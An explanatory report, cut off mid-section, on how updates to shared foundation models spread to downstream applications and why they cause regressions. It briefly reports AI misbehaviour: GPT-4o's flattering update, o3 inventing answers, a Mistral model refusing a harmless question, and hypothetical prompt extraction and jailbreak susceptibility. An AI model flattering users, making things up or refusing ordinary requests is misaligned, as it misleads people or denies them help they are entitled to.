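# Shared foundation models and correlated failure: how updates spread and why they are hard to test

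## What does it mean for many applications to share one model?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Few companies can afford that, so most developers pay to use somebody else's model. Their product sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back. Applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now rely on a small number of models, mostly from the US and China.

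A provider is the company that trains, serves and updates the model, and a downstream application is a product that a developer builds on it. An improvement to the model can reach thousands of these applications at once, and so can a mistake. Article 3 of the EU AI Act includes this spread in its definition of "systemic risk", which is a risk from the most capable models that can pass at scale from the provider to downstream applications.

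OpenAI's catalogue shows how different those products can be. The company's *Changelog* (2026) records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model for demanding reasoning and coding, on 17 November 2026. A week later, OpenAI released a healthcare version, which is the same model inside software for clinical questions. A cheaper related model, GPT-6 Luna, turns text and images into structured answers that another program can use directly.

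The example throughout is three invented products built on the same model. A clinic's intake assistant talks to patients before a nurse does and writes the nurse a summary. A software firm sells a coding tool that changes programs and runs their tests. A bank's complaint sorter reads each letter and picks one of twelve departments to handle it.

### From the patient's words to the reply

Suppose a patient types into the clinic's app that she has had a headache for three days and that painkillers do not help. Before sending her message to the model, the app adds the developer's prompt (also called a system prompt), a page of standing instructions to collect the symptoms, ask about warning signs, offer no diagnosis, and write the summary once there is enough information. The app may also attach her age and her list of medicines. OpenAI's guide to text generation compares the developer's message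 to a function in a program and the user's message to the function's arguments. The developer's message contains the rules, the user's message contains the material they apply to, and the developer's message takes priority.

The app sends the bundle through the provider's API, an interface that lets one program call another. It also sends the name of a model and some settings, such as how much reasoning the model should do before it answers. The developer can "pin" one dated version by name, or use a name that refers to whichever version the provider currently prefers.

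The provider's serving software receives the request, picks a server, runs the model there and assembles the reply. It may also run filters that block harmful requests or answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described running its Claude models on three makes of chip, each with its own optimisations. A single model is too large for one chip, so it is spread over tens of chips or more.

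This is the first step that uses the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far. The serving software picks one of the likelier tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Here the reply is "Have you hit your head recently?" The patient says yes, she fell off her bicycle on Tuesday. The model then processes the whole exchange, including her answer, and this time the reply is a summary that mentions the fall in its first line. The clinic's own code reads the summary and puts it in the urgent queue.

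Control over all this divides roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who can change it | A change that could alter the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and attached records | Developer | A new instruction about which questions to ask |
| Model name and settings in the request | Developer, within the provider's options | Less reasoning, for a faster answer |
| Serving software and filters | Provider | A new rule for choosing servers or drawing tokens |
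| Weights | Provider | A further round of training |
| Code that handles the reply | Developer | A new test for what counts as urgent |

Training produces the model's weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. This stage uses less computing power, and a provider can repeat it on a released model without redoing pre-training.

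A model usually runs with other software that lets it, for example, search the web or keep track of a long task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Where the developer has downloaded an "open-weight" model and runs it on its own machines, the developer takes over the provider's rows in the table. The provider then cannot change or repair the model under the application.

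### What counts as an update

An update is any change by the provider that alters the model's behaviour, whether in the weights, the provider's instructions, the settings or the serving software. The definition is this wide because the clinic sees only the replies, which can get worse for any of these reasons. The model's name does not reliably show whether it has been updated. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, notes that a provider can change how much computation goes into reasoning without changing the version name customers see. Earlier tests may then overstate the quality of the service the customer now gets.

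Sources disagree about how often providers change a model without announcing it. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that calls models from several providers, includes unannounced changes made when capacity is short, such as storing the weights at lower precision or sending requests to a smaller model. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributed that summer's bad replies to bugs. The clinic would find it hard to tell these two causes apart through the API.

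How far an effect spreads also depends on which layer changes. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the software and instructions around the model. These changes also affected two sister products but not the API, so a clinic or bank that called the same models through the API with its own prompt would have noticed nothing. All of these applications would have been exposed if the fault had been in the model's weights.

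### One update, three results

A general-purpose model is one whose range of uses its maker has not fixed in advance. The EU AI Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A narrow system is built for a single specified task and setting. A bank that wanted a complaint sorter used to train one on its own old letters, and retraining it did not affect systems at other organizations, such as clinics. The sorter's job is still just as narrow, but the model that reads the letters is now general-purpose and belongs to a company that may never have seen a complaint to this bank.

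Suppose the provider learns that many users find the model's questions tiresome. It post-trains the model to proceed with the task, making sensible assumptions when the request is vague. The coding tool improves. It used to stop and ask which of two files to change. Now it picks one, runs the tests, and tries the other if they fail, so a wrong guess wastes only a minute. The complaint sorter doesn't change, because it never asked questions and only outputs the name of a department.

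The intake assistant gets the same message about a three-day headache and writes the summary without asking any questions. The summary is tidy and accurate, but it leaves out the fall, so the clinic's code puts it in the routine queue. The clinic has not changed its prompt or its code. Meanwhile, the provider's average test score has gone up, quite possibly with good reason.

The clinic has suffered a regression, which means that something that worked before an update no longer works after it. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns customers to expect changes in behaviour between dated versions, even though the company tries to keep the API stable. The answer to a request can therefore change even if the request's format stays the same and the software still accepts the answer.

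The example is made up, but *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a commentary on a study by The Future Society, a civil-society organisation, describes a very similar hypothetical case. A routine update to the underlying model causes a start-up's mental-health assistant to begin echoing its patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance. The commentary appeared soon after OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users.

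It is hard to tell from the description of a change which product it will make worse. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to keep answers short. In combination with other prompt changes, it made the coding worse, and the company removed it four days later. Such an instruction sounds safe for a coding tool because its users mostly want the code.

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Sharing a model makes this possible but does not guarantee it, and in the example only one of the three products failed. Products that rely on the same behaviour are most at risk of failing together. If fifty other clinics run intake assistants on the model with similar prompts, many of those assistants may stop asking about head injuries in the same week. A patient who tries a second clinic's app as a precaution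 might not be asked about them there either.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same individuals more often than their separate error rates would predict. Systems that shared training data reliably did. Results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed and depended a good deal on how the researchers had adapted the model to each task.

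Correlation can also appear inside one firm. Blier-Wong describes an insurer that uses a single outside model both to set prices and to estimate what open claims will cost. When the insurer adopts a new version, both sets of figures can shift at once. Buying a backup from another vendor may not help, because that product may run on the same model.

### Outages, standing faults and update faults

The easiest kind of model failure to recognise is an outage, when no usable answer comes back. Since September 2026 OpenAI has returned a specific error code when a model is temporarily overloaded, sometimes with how long to wait before trying again. The clinic's code can detect this error and either try again or show the patient a telephone number, so the error isn't filed as a medical summary. An outage may stop the assistant, the coding tool and the sorter in the same second, which makes it about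 as correlated as a failure can be.

A standing fault is one that the model has had for as long as the application has used it. For instance, general-purpose models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. If the intake assistant misreads patients who write in Somali, it has done so since its first day, and the clinic could have discovered this before launch and arranged an interpreter. Standing faults can do a great deal of harm, but they don't change, so what the clinic learned about them in March is still true in June.

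An update fault is introduced by a change to a model that used to do the job. The model's replies are still grammatical and carry no error code. The clinic's tests in March were accurate at the time, but they could not detect a fault introduced later. The rest of this report focuses mainly on update faults because they make sound evidence about an application out of date, and can do so for many applications at once.

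Faults that begin in the same layer can cause either outages or wrong answers. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), a study that looks for bugs in serving software, lists crashes, hangs and silent output errors among the possible results. The clinic would see a crash or a hang as an outage, but it could mistake a silent error for a normal answer.

Whether a defect is a standing fault or an update fault also depends on the application's history. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026, and three days later announced that it had fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. If the bug was there from the start, it was a standing fault for a developer who built a new product on GPT-6 Sol that week, but an update fault for one who had just moved a working product over from an older model. Products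 that handled only text were unaffected. The fix was also an update, and it reached the affected applications without their developers changing any code, though OpenAI advised them to rerun their tests.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for one make of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. In late August 2025, it shipped a rewrite that it believed fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, which the workaround had been hiding by accident. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens now sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only under certain loads and configurations. Although the compiler bug was old, this was an update fault because the bad replies were new to applications that had worked in July.

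## How does a change to a model reach the applications built on it?

Which updates an application receives depends largely on whether its requests name a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, is a dated, nominally fixed version of a model. An alias, such as gemini-flash-latest, is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Pinning an application to one snapshot gives the developer some control over when the model changes, but the provider can still change the software that runs the snapshot and will eventually shut the snapshot down.

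### Aliases and rerouted names

Whenever Google releases a new model, it points the "latest" alias for that type of model to the new one, and it emails developers two weeks beforehand. The alias gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash, then still a preview, in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, according to Google's release notes. Developers who use the alias have in effect agreed to these switches in advance. They can avoid a switch, or reverse it afterward, by naming the older version instead of the alias, as long as Google still runs that version.

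An undated model name is not always updated to point to a newer model. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether switching from gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 to gpt-5-mini was a safe way to prepare for the snapshot's shutdown. It was not, because OpenAI now lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* likewise gives the same retirement date for the dated and undated names of Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed gemini-2.5-pro both as an automatically updated alias and as the stable version behind that alias, so developers could not have told from the name alone which one they were using.

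Google also reroutes names that it never advertised as aliases. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began sending all requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google advises developers to name a specific stable model in most live products, because stable models "usually don't change". A developer who followed this advice in August was moved to a different model in October under the same name, and could not switch back.

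Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, has later examples. On 2 November, Google announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, at the new model's prices. The two models do not accept all the same settings, so developers may need to change an application's code as well as test it again. From 15 December, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had released Argon only two months earlier, as its most capable model. It warned that Carbon can spend longer thinking about hard tasks, and told developers to check how long their software waits for a reply. According to the notices, Google reroutes seven model names in all between 8 October and 15 December.

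Rerouting prevents an outage, but the clinic then gets no error to warn it that the model answering its patients is no longer the one it tested.

### A new default in ChatGPT

A provider chooses the default model in its own chat product and decides which others appear in the menu. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default in ChatGPT the same day. GPT-4o and several other models immediately disappeared from the menu for most users, who had no time to compare old and new. Unlike the models it replaced, GPT-5 passed each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned before answering.

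Many users complained, some because their workflows broke and others because they missed GPT-4o's manner. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying users could choose GPT-4o again, and it was back in their menus within a week. Users had no technical way to refuse the change. They got the old model back because they protested and OpenAI still had it running.

GPT-4o stayed available in the API. OpenAI added GPT-5 there under new names, and products that used the gpt-4o-2024-08-06 snapshot the day before the launch could still use it the day after. OpenAI plans to serve that snapshot until 14 January 2027. Reports that OpenAI "retired" GPT-4o overnight are therefore roughly right about ChatGPT but wrong about most applications built on the API.

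ChatGPT users had about two weeks' warning before GPT-4o was permanently removed. AI CERTs, a company that sells training and certificates, dates the announcement to 29 January 2026 and the removal to 13 February. The API name chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias for the version used in ChatGPT, closed on 17 February after three months' notice. Developers who had pinned a GPT-4o snapshot from August or November 2024 could keep using it for another eleven months.

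### Retirement of a snapshot

Anthropic says it retires old models because they occupy chips that newer ones could use. A model is "deprecated" once its provider announces its retirement, though it usually keeps working until the retirement date. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud, sets the retirement date when it launches a model. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists only the earliest possible dates, and Google confirms the exact ones later.

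| Provider | Minimum notice | How long a snapshot lasted, or will last | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 16 months | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14 months | Fail |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews, no stated minimum for stable models | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 17 months; Gemini 3.7 Flash: 8 weeks | Fail or go to another model |
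| Microsoft | 60 days by email for generally available models | 18 months as a rule | Fail or go to another model |

The notice that providers actually give before retiring a model varies. Anthropic gave about six months for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, but has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. OpenAI gave three months for its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, half the minimum it now publishes for generally available models. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to give less notice when there is a safety, security or compliance problem.

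For most types of deployment, Azure customers can let Microsoft upgrade the model as soon as there is a new default, postpone the upgrade until the old version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades. If they refuse, the deployment stops working when the old version retires, and Microsoft grants no extensions. The clinic might sensibly still choose this last option, because patients can telephone if the assistant stops working, whereas an untested model may send them to the wrong queue.

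On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two GPT-4o snapshots and moved "Standard" deployments, which run in a single region, to GPT-5.1. Until then it had not offered GPT-5.1 as a Standard deployment anywhere, so a developer who wanted to test the new model beforehand had to use another type of deployment.

Once a model is retired, application developers generally cannot go back to it. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to run a model past its shutdown date. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer them publicly again, but for now developers whose products need Claude Sonnet 4 cannot get it from Anthropic's API.

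A developer may also have fine-tuned a model, training a private variant of it on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down these variants when it shuts down the original model. If the bank's complaint sorter is a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, the bank will lose it on 14 January 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops letting existing customers train new variants through its self-service platform. The bank may then have to get the same results from a general model with a longer prompt.

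Many products use a model through an intermediary, which can withdraw it before the developer does. Snowflake, a data company, announced in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that it would withdraw Claude Opus 4 on 1 May, six weeks before Anthropic retired it. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, normally emails its customers 14 days before a retirement, though it may adjust this notice period to fit the original provider's schedule. Make, an automation platform, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after 15 June.

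A retired model may have no suitable replacement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness application wrote that its data had to be processed in Canada, but the successors Google recommended seemed to run only in US, EU or global locations. *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a system that used the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even small shifts in its answers endangered the whole system. Its developer had built on a preview model, for which Google promises only two weeks' notice.

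### What pinning buys

Suppose the clinic built its assistant on gpt-5-2025-08-07 as soon as it came out, and pinned the assistant to that version. The clinic is hypothetical, but the dates come from OpenAI.

| Date | At OpenAI | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Releases the snapshot | Tests the assistant and pins it |
| 13 November 2025 | Date of the GPT-5.1 snapshot | Stays where it is |
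| 11 June 2026 | Gives six months' notice | Starts testing GPT-5.5, the replacement first recommended |
| By mid-November 2026 | Recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead | Has to decide whether to test again |
| 30 November 2026 | Closes its Evals tool for testing models | Needs to have moved its tests elsewhere |
| 11 December 2026 | Shuts down the snapshot and the gpt-5 alias | Has moved, or gets errors |

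The clinic gets sixteen months on a model it has tested, including six months' notice before it is retired. During those six months, the clinic can run the old and new models on the same patient messages and compare the results, as OpenAI recommends before a switch. But when the clinic switches, it takes on the changes from several generations of models at once. A rival that had adopted each release would have received those changes a few at a time, and could more easily have worked out which release caused a given problem.

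Pinning also means that applications switch models at different times. In March 2026, Azure listed 5 February 2027 as its retirement date for the same GPT-5 snapshot, so a second clinic on Azure would have eight more weeks than the first. If the bank's sorter uses GPT-4o mini and the software firm's coding tool uses GPT-5.1, both through OpenAI's API, their deadlines are 14 January and 1 April. A flaw in behavior shared by the newer models would reach these four products over about four months, and the first operator affected might warn the others.

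How much this helps depends on when developers switch. Everyone still using gpt-5-2025-08-07 through OpenAI's own API has the same final day and the same recommended replacement. If most developers wait until December, their applications will still change models at about the same time, though with more warning.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Pinning does not cover the instructions and settings that a provider controls. In a chat or coding product, the provider can change the standing instructions at any time. Users usually get no notice and cannot keep the old wording. The provider can restore it quickly, as Anthropic did when it removed the instruction that had made Claude Code worse. Such changes do not affect products built on the API, and the Claude Code instruction did not affect them.

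An API developer depends on the provider's settings. Stating a setting in each request protects the application from a change to the default, but only while the provider accepts the setting. One common setting, "temperature", controls how randomly the model chooses the next token. A bank may have set it to zero to make its sorter more likely to send identical letters to the same department. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and advises developers to guide the model through the prompt instead. The bank could keep the setting by staying with an older version of the API and an older model, until Anthropic retires that model. Google deprecated the same three settings in July.

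The provider alone decides on changes to its serving software. It rarely announces them, developers cannot decline them, and only the provider can reverse them. Microsoft promises more than most providers. It says that for generally available models, the weights and the API stay fixed, and security patches to the software that runs them do not affect outputs. This promise covers only what the patches are meant to do. Anthropic also did not intend to change its models' answers when it removed a workaround in August 2025, but applications got worse replies under the same model name. Developers could have noticed only by monitoring the replies.

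With open weights, an application's developer decides when to replace the model and can return to the old version by loading the old files. No notice period is needed, because a new release changes nothing until the developer installs it. This holds only for developers who run the model on their own machines. Snowflake's list for May 2026 also included two open-weight models from OpenAI, and customers who used them through Snowflake lost access there, just as they did to Claude Opus 4. They could still download the same weights and run them elsewhere if they had the machines and staff.

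### What a count of changelogs can show

The Future Society tried to measure how many updates matter for safety. Its researchers examined 143 changelogs, which are providers' public lists of changes, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, they report that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk and that 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

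To get these figures, the researchers sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk named in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. They counted new features, greater capabilities and wider deployment as changes that could raise risk. They want a full risk assessment for changes such as longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chat product, and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. The iPhone launch let more people use the model but did not necessarily change its answers.

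"Could raise" therefore means that an update belonged to a type that could plausibly lead to harm. The 61.1% figure is a reasonable basis for looking more closely at such updates, but it does not estimate how many made a model more dangerous or broke a working application. The update behind the clinic's regression might not have been counted in the 61.1%, since a provider could have described it as a small improvement in style.

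The 4.8% may instead understate safety work, because a large release can include important safety work without concentrating on it. The denominator is also unclear, because neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of updates out of 143. Changelogs contain only what providers choose to announce, so they leave out quieter changes to serving software.

The same updates also improved accuracy over the models' first releases, by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. A developer who refused every update during those fifteen months would have missed these gains.

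Retirement pages are a simpler and more recent measure of how much change developers have to handle. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's page had 34 entries for models due to shut down between 1 December and 1 April, many of them for speech and images. Developers have to choose and test a replacement for each of these models they still use.

### Fixes use the same routes

Central control also lets a provider fix a fault once for every application. Suppose researchers discover a phrase that makes the model ignore an application developer's instructions, so that anyone who types it into the clinic's app can read the hidden prompt and perhaps the records attached to it. The provider can add a filter to its serving software and protect every application the same day, including the pinned ones, without any work by their developers. With software that each customer installs, thousands of firms would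 have to hear about the flaw and apply a patch, and some never would.

The provider may instead need to retrain the model, which produces new weights and normally a new snapshot. An application that uses an alias gets the repair when the alias moves to the new snapshot, but the clinic's application, which is pinned to the old one, does not get it until the clinic migrates. Anthropic formally labels models "legacy" when they still run but will receive no further updates. A developer using downloaded weights also goes without the repair until they switch to the new model, and no retirement date forces them to switch.

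Speed matters most when the update itself is faulty. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, and fixed GPT-6 Sol's image understanding about as quickly. Similarly, OpenAI's and Microsoft's notice periods have emergency exceptions so that the companies don't have to keep offering a model for six more months if it turns out to be unsafe.

So the clinic has to choose between two risks. If it pins its model, it avoids the risk that a new model stops asking about head injuries, but it stays exposed for longer to any flaw that only a new model repairs. The Future Society found that about one announced update in twenty is mainly a safety or security update, so most of the updates the clinic skips by pinning probably have other main purposes, but a single missed repair could matter more than all the rest. The clinic can reduce both risks by testing each new snapshot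 soon after its release and switching as soon as the tests pass, but it would then have to do the work of a migration several times a year.

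## Why can a model that improves overall get worse at some tasks?

As with the intake assistant, an update can raise a model's average score and still make one application's task worse. Experiments provide strong evidence for some of the reasons, at least in small models. Other reasons are based on simple reasoning and a handful of cases.

### One set of weights for every task

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. For each weight, the training software calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. A training step moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, controls the distance.

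Suppose the provider trains the model on coding (task A), while the clinic uses it for patient intake (task B). The step changes the weights by −η∇L_A, so it changes the loss on B by about

ΔL_B ≈ −η(∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The dot product in brackets multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training on coding also improves intake. If it is zero, intake stays about the same, and if it is negative, the gradients conflict and intake gets worse.

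Take a model with only two weights, where A's gradient is (3, 1), B's is (1, −4) and η is 0.1. The step lowers the first weight by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. A's loss falls by 0.1 × (3×3 + 1×1) = 1.0, and B's loss rises by −0.1 × (3×1 + 1×(−4)) = 0.1. Lowering the first weight reduces both losses, but lowering the second raises B's. The average of the two losses still falls by 0.45, so a provider that checked only the average would see an improvement.

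Training on both tasks at once would have avoided the problem. The two gradients sum to (4, −3), and a step in the opposite direction lowers A's loss by 0.9 and B's by 1.6. But the provider needs examples of task B to do this, and it has probably never seen the clinic's conversations.

The formula is accurate only for small steps, and an update consists of many of them. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) tested it on a model that both interprets and generates images. The two tasks' gradients conflicted, and the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed changes. This is good evidence about single steps, but it doesn't show how the conflicts add up over weeks of training.

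In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied whole training runs on a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. SFT on maths raised maths accuracy from 82.0% to 84.4% but lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 15%. Training on maths, science, logic and code one after another left logic accuracy at 9%. When they mixed the four subjects together, accuracy improved on all of them, much as in the two-weight example.

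They then tried reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL on maths raised maths scores by 3.6 percentage points and science scores by 7.6. Across all the runs, only one of the twelve scores on untrained subjects fell, by 0.4 points. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that under RL the weight changes for different subjects were almost exactly at right angles (their dot products were close to zero). That would explain why training on one subject did so little harm to the others, but not why scores on untrained subjects rose by an average of 2.3 points.

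### Forgetting during further training

A model can lose old abilities while learning something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) over dozens of training runs. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. After each run, they tested the new skill and various unrelated old ones. They varied the training settings so that they could compare the two methods at the same level of new skill. RL left the old scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The difference was largest for maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on the old tasks.

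Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on the others, which included two sets of safety tests. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

| Training task | SFT: gain on it | SFT: drop on others | RL: gain on it | RL: drop on others |
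|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative drop is a small improvement.

Both teams attribute RL's advantage to its use of the model's own answers. Training on an answer the model was already fairly likely to give requires only a small adjustment, whereas an outside example may be quite unlike anything the model would have written. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with SFT also forgot much less when it wrote a new set of examples at the start of each pass through the training questions.

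The teams disagree about what predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues propose KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved. If the old model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the new one gives it with probability q(y), the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

summed over all possible answers. Suppose the old model responds to a vague coding request with a question 90% of the time and with code 10% of the time. If the new model does each half the time, the divergence is 0.37. If it asks only 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. If nothing has changed, it is zero. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence only on the new task, and claim that it predicts the damage to old ones. A provider could then estimate the harm to intake assistants and complaint sorters without having any of their data.

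KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models tested. The researchers also worked out which set of correct labels would change the classifier least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. They tried two kinds of SFT, one using examples from a larger model and one using the trained model's own initial answers. In four of six comparisons, the kind with the larger divergence caused less forgetting.

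Part of this disagreement may come from the methods. Chen and colleagues pooled tasks whose divergences ranged from 0.4 to over 1,000, and a single straight line is unlikely to fit such a range. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted curves instead. In both studies, RL produced much smaller divergences than SFT and caused much less forgetting. KL therefore seems useful for telling a gentle update from a drastic one, but less reliable for comparing two drastic ones. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which studied damage to the internal circuits of a small Qwen model, also starts from the premise that KL does not fully predict forgetting.

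In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied real releases of open models rather than controlled training. They tried to predict which individual answers would go wrong after an update. For example, an old Qwen version correctly answered that the loudest animal on Earth is the blue whale, but the new version answered the howler monkey. No measure worked best for every update, but KL and similar measures helped most often on harder maths and code, while the new model's confidence was a better guide for multiple-choice questions.

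Two further papers suggest why SFT causes forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that mixes one old behaviour with one new one. If all the training examples show the new behaviour, the best fit gives the old one no weight, even though the model could represent both. If a fraction λ of the examples show the old behaviour, the best fit gives it a weight of λ. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of this forgetting to tokens in the example answers to which the model gave very low probability because it strongly favoured another token. Leaving these tokens out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the tests used.

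RL is not always safer than SFT. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a Qwen model trained with SFT did better than the RL models on a hard science test outside its training. The SFT examples came from a larger Qwen model, and they caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model, which had less in common with their source. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with RL also began to forget once the new task was different enough from anything it already did.

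Forgetting is therefore well established in models with up to about 8 billion weights that train on one new task at a time. Commercial providers train much larger models on data mixtures they rarely publish, and those mixtures may well include old material to limit forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their rule holds for the largest models. It is also unknown how many regressions in commercial updates come from forgetting.

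### A different balance of rewards

A model can keep an ability after an update but use it less often, because the provider has changed what it rewards. During post-training, a provider may score each reply on several qualities and add the scores using different weights. Suppose that asking the patient a question scores 0.2 for progress and 0.9 for caution, while writing the summary immediately scores 0.9 for progress and 0.4 for caution. If progress counts for 40% of the total and caution for 60%, asking scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.60. If progress counts for 45% and caution for 55%, writing the summary scores higher, at 0.625 to 0.585.

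Training pushes the model towards whichever reply scores higher, so this small change could turn a model that usually asks into one that seldom does, even though the provider still rewards caution. A change in rewards contributed to GPT-4o's flattering replies after its April 2025 update, which a later section examines.

Developers of coding models often care about "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, because a program can run the tests and keep the attempt that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training for pass@k concentrates on hard problems, since ten attempts at an easy one almost always include a success already. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if training on the hard problems interferes with the easy ones, pass@k can rise while pass@1, the chance of being right first time, falls. It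 illustrates the effect with language models on maths and coding problems.

For example, suppose a provider changes only how it counts success, and the resulting update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 10% to 30% but lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 60%. Average pass@10 rises from 83% to 99%, while average pass@1 falls from 50% to 45%. The software firm's coding tool gets better because it can run tests and try again, but the clinic's assistant gets worse because it has only one chance to reply to the patient.

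### Answers, refusals and inventions

Some qualities trade off against each other. A model that refuses more requests will give fewer dangerous answers and also fewer useful ones. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-weight Mistral model that became overcautious after training on human preferences. Before the training, it answered "What are the toughest questions in the world?" with examples. Afterwards, it avoided a direct answer. When the model was trained with one method on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, a GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's replies 56.0% of the time and the old model's 24.1% of the time, so the update improved the model overall but made its replies worse for about one request in four.

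A model that answers more questions may also make more things up. OpenAI gave an example in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the report on tests and risks that a provider issues with a model. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for the older o1. But o3 also invented answers to 33% of the questions, about twice o1's 16%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. The stronger model might suit someone looking for leads that they will check anyway, but the clinic would rather have a blank in the summary than the name of a medicine the patient does not take.

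*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable problem at Anthropic. Claude 4 was the company's most capable model family when it came out in 2025, but an assessment during training found that the models had become more susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

### A prompt written for the old model

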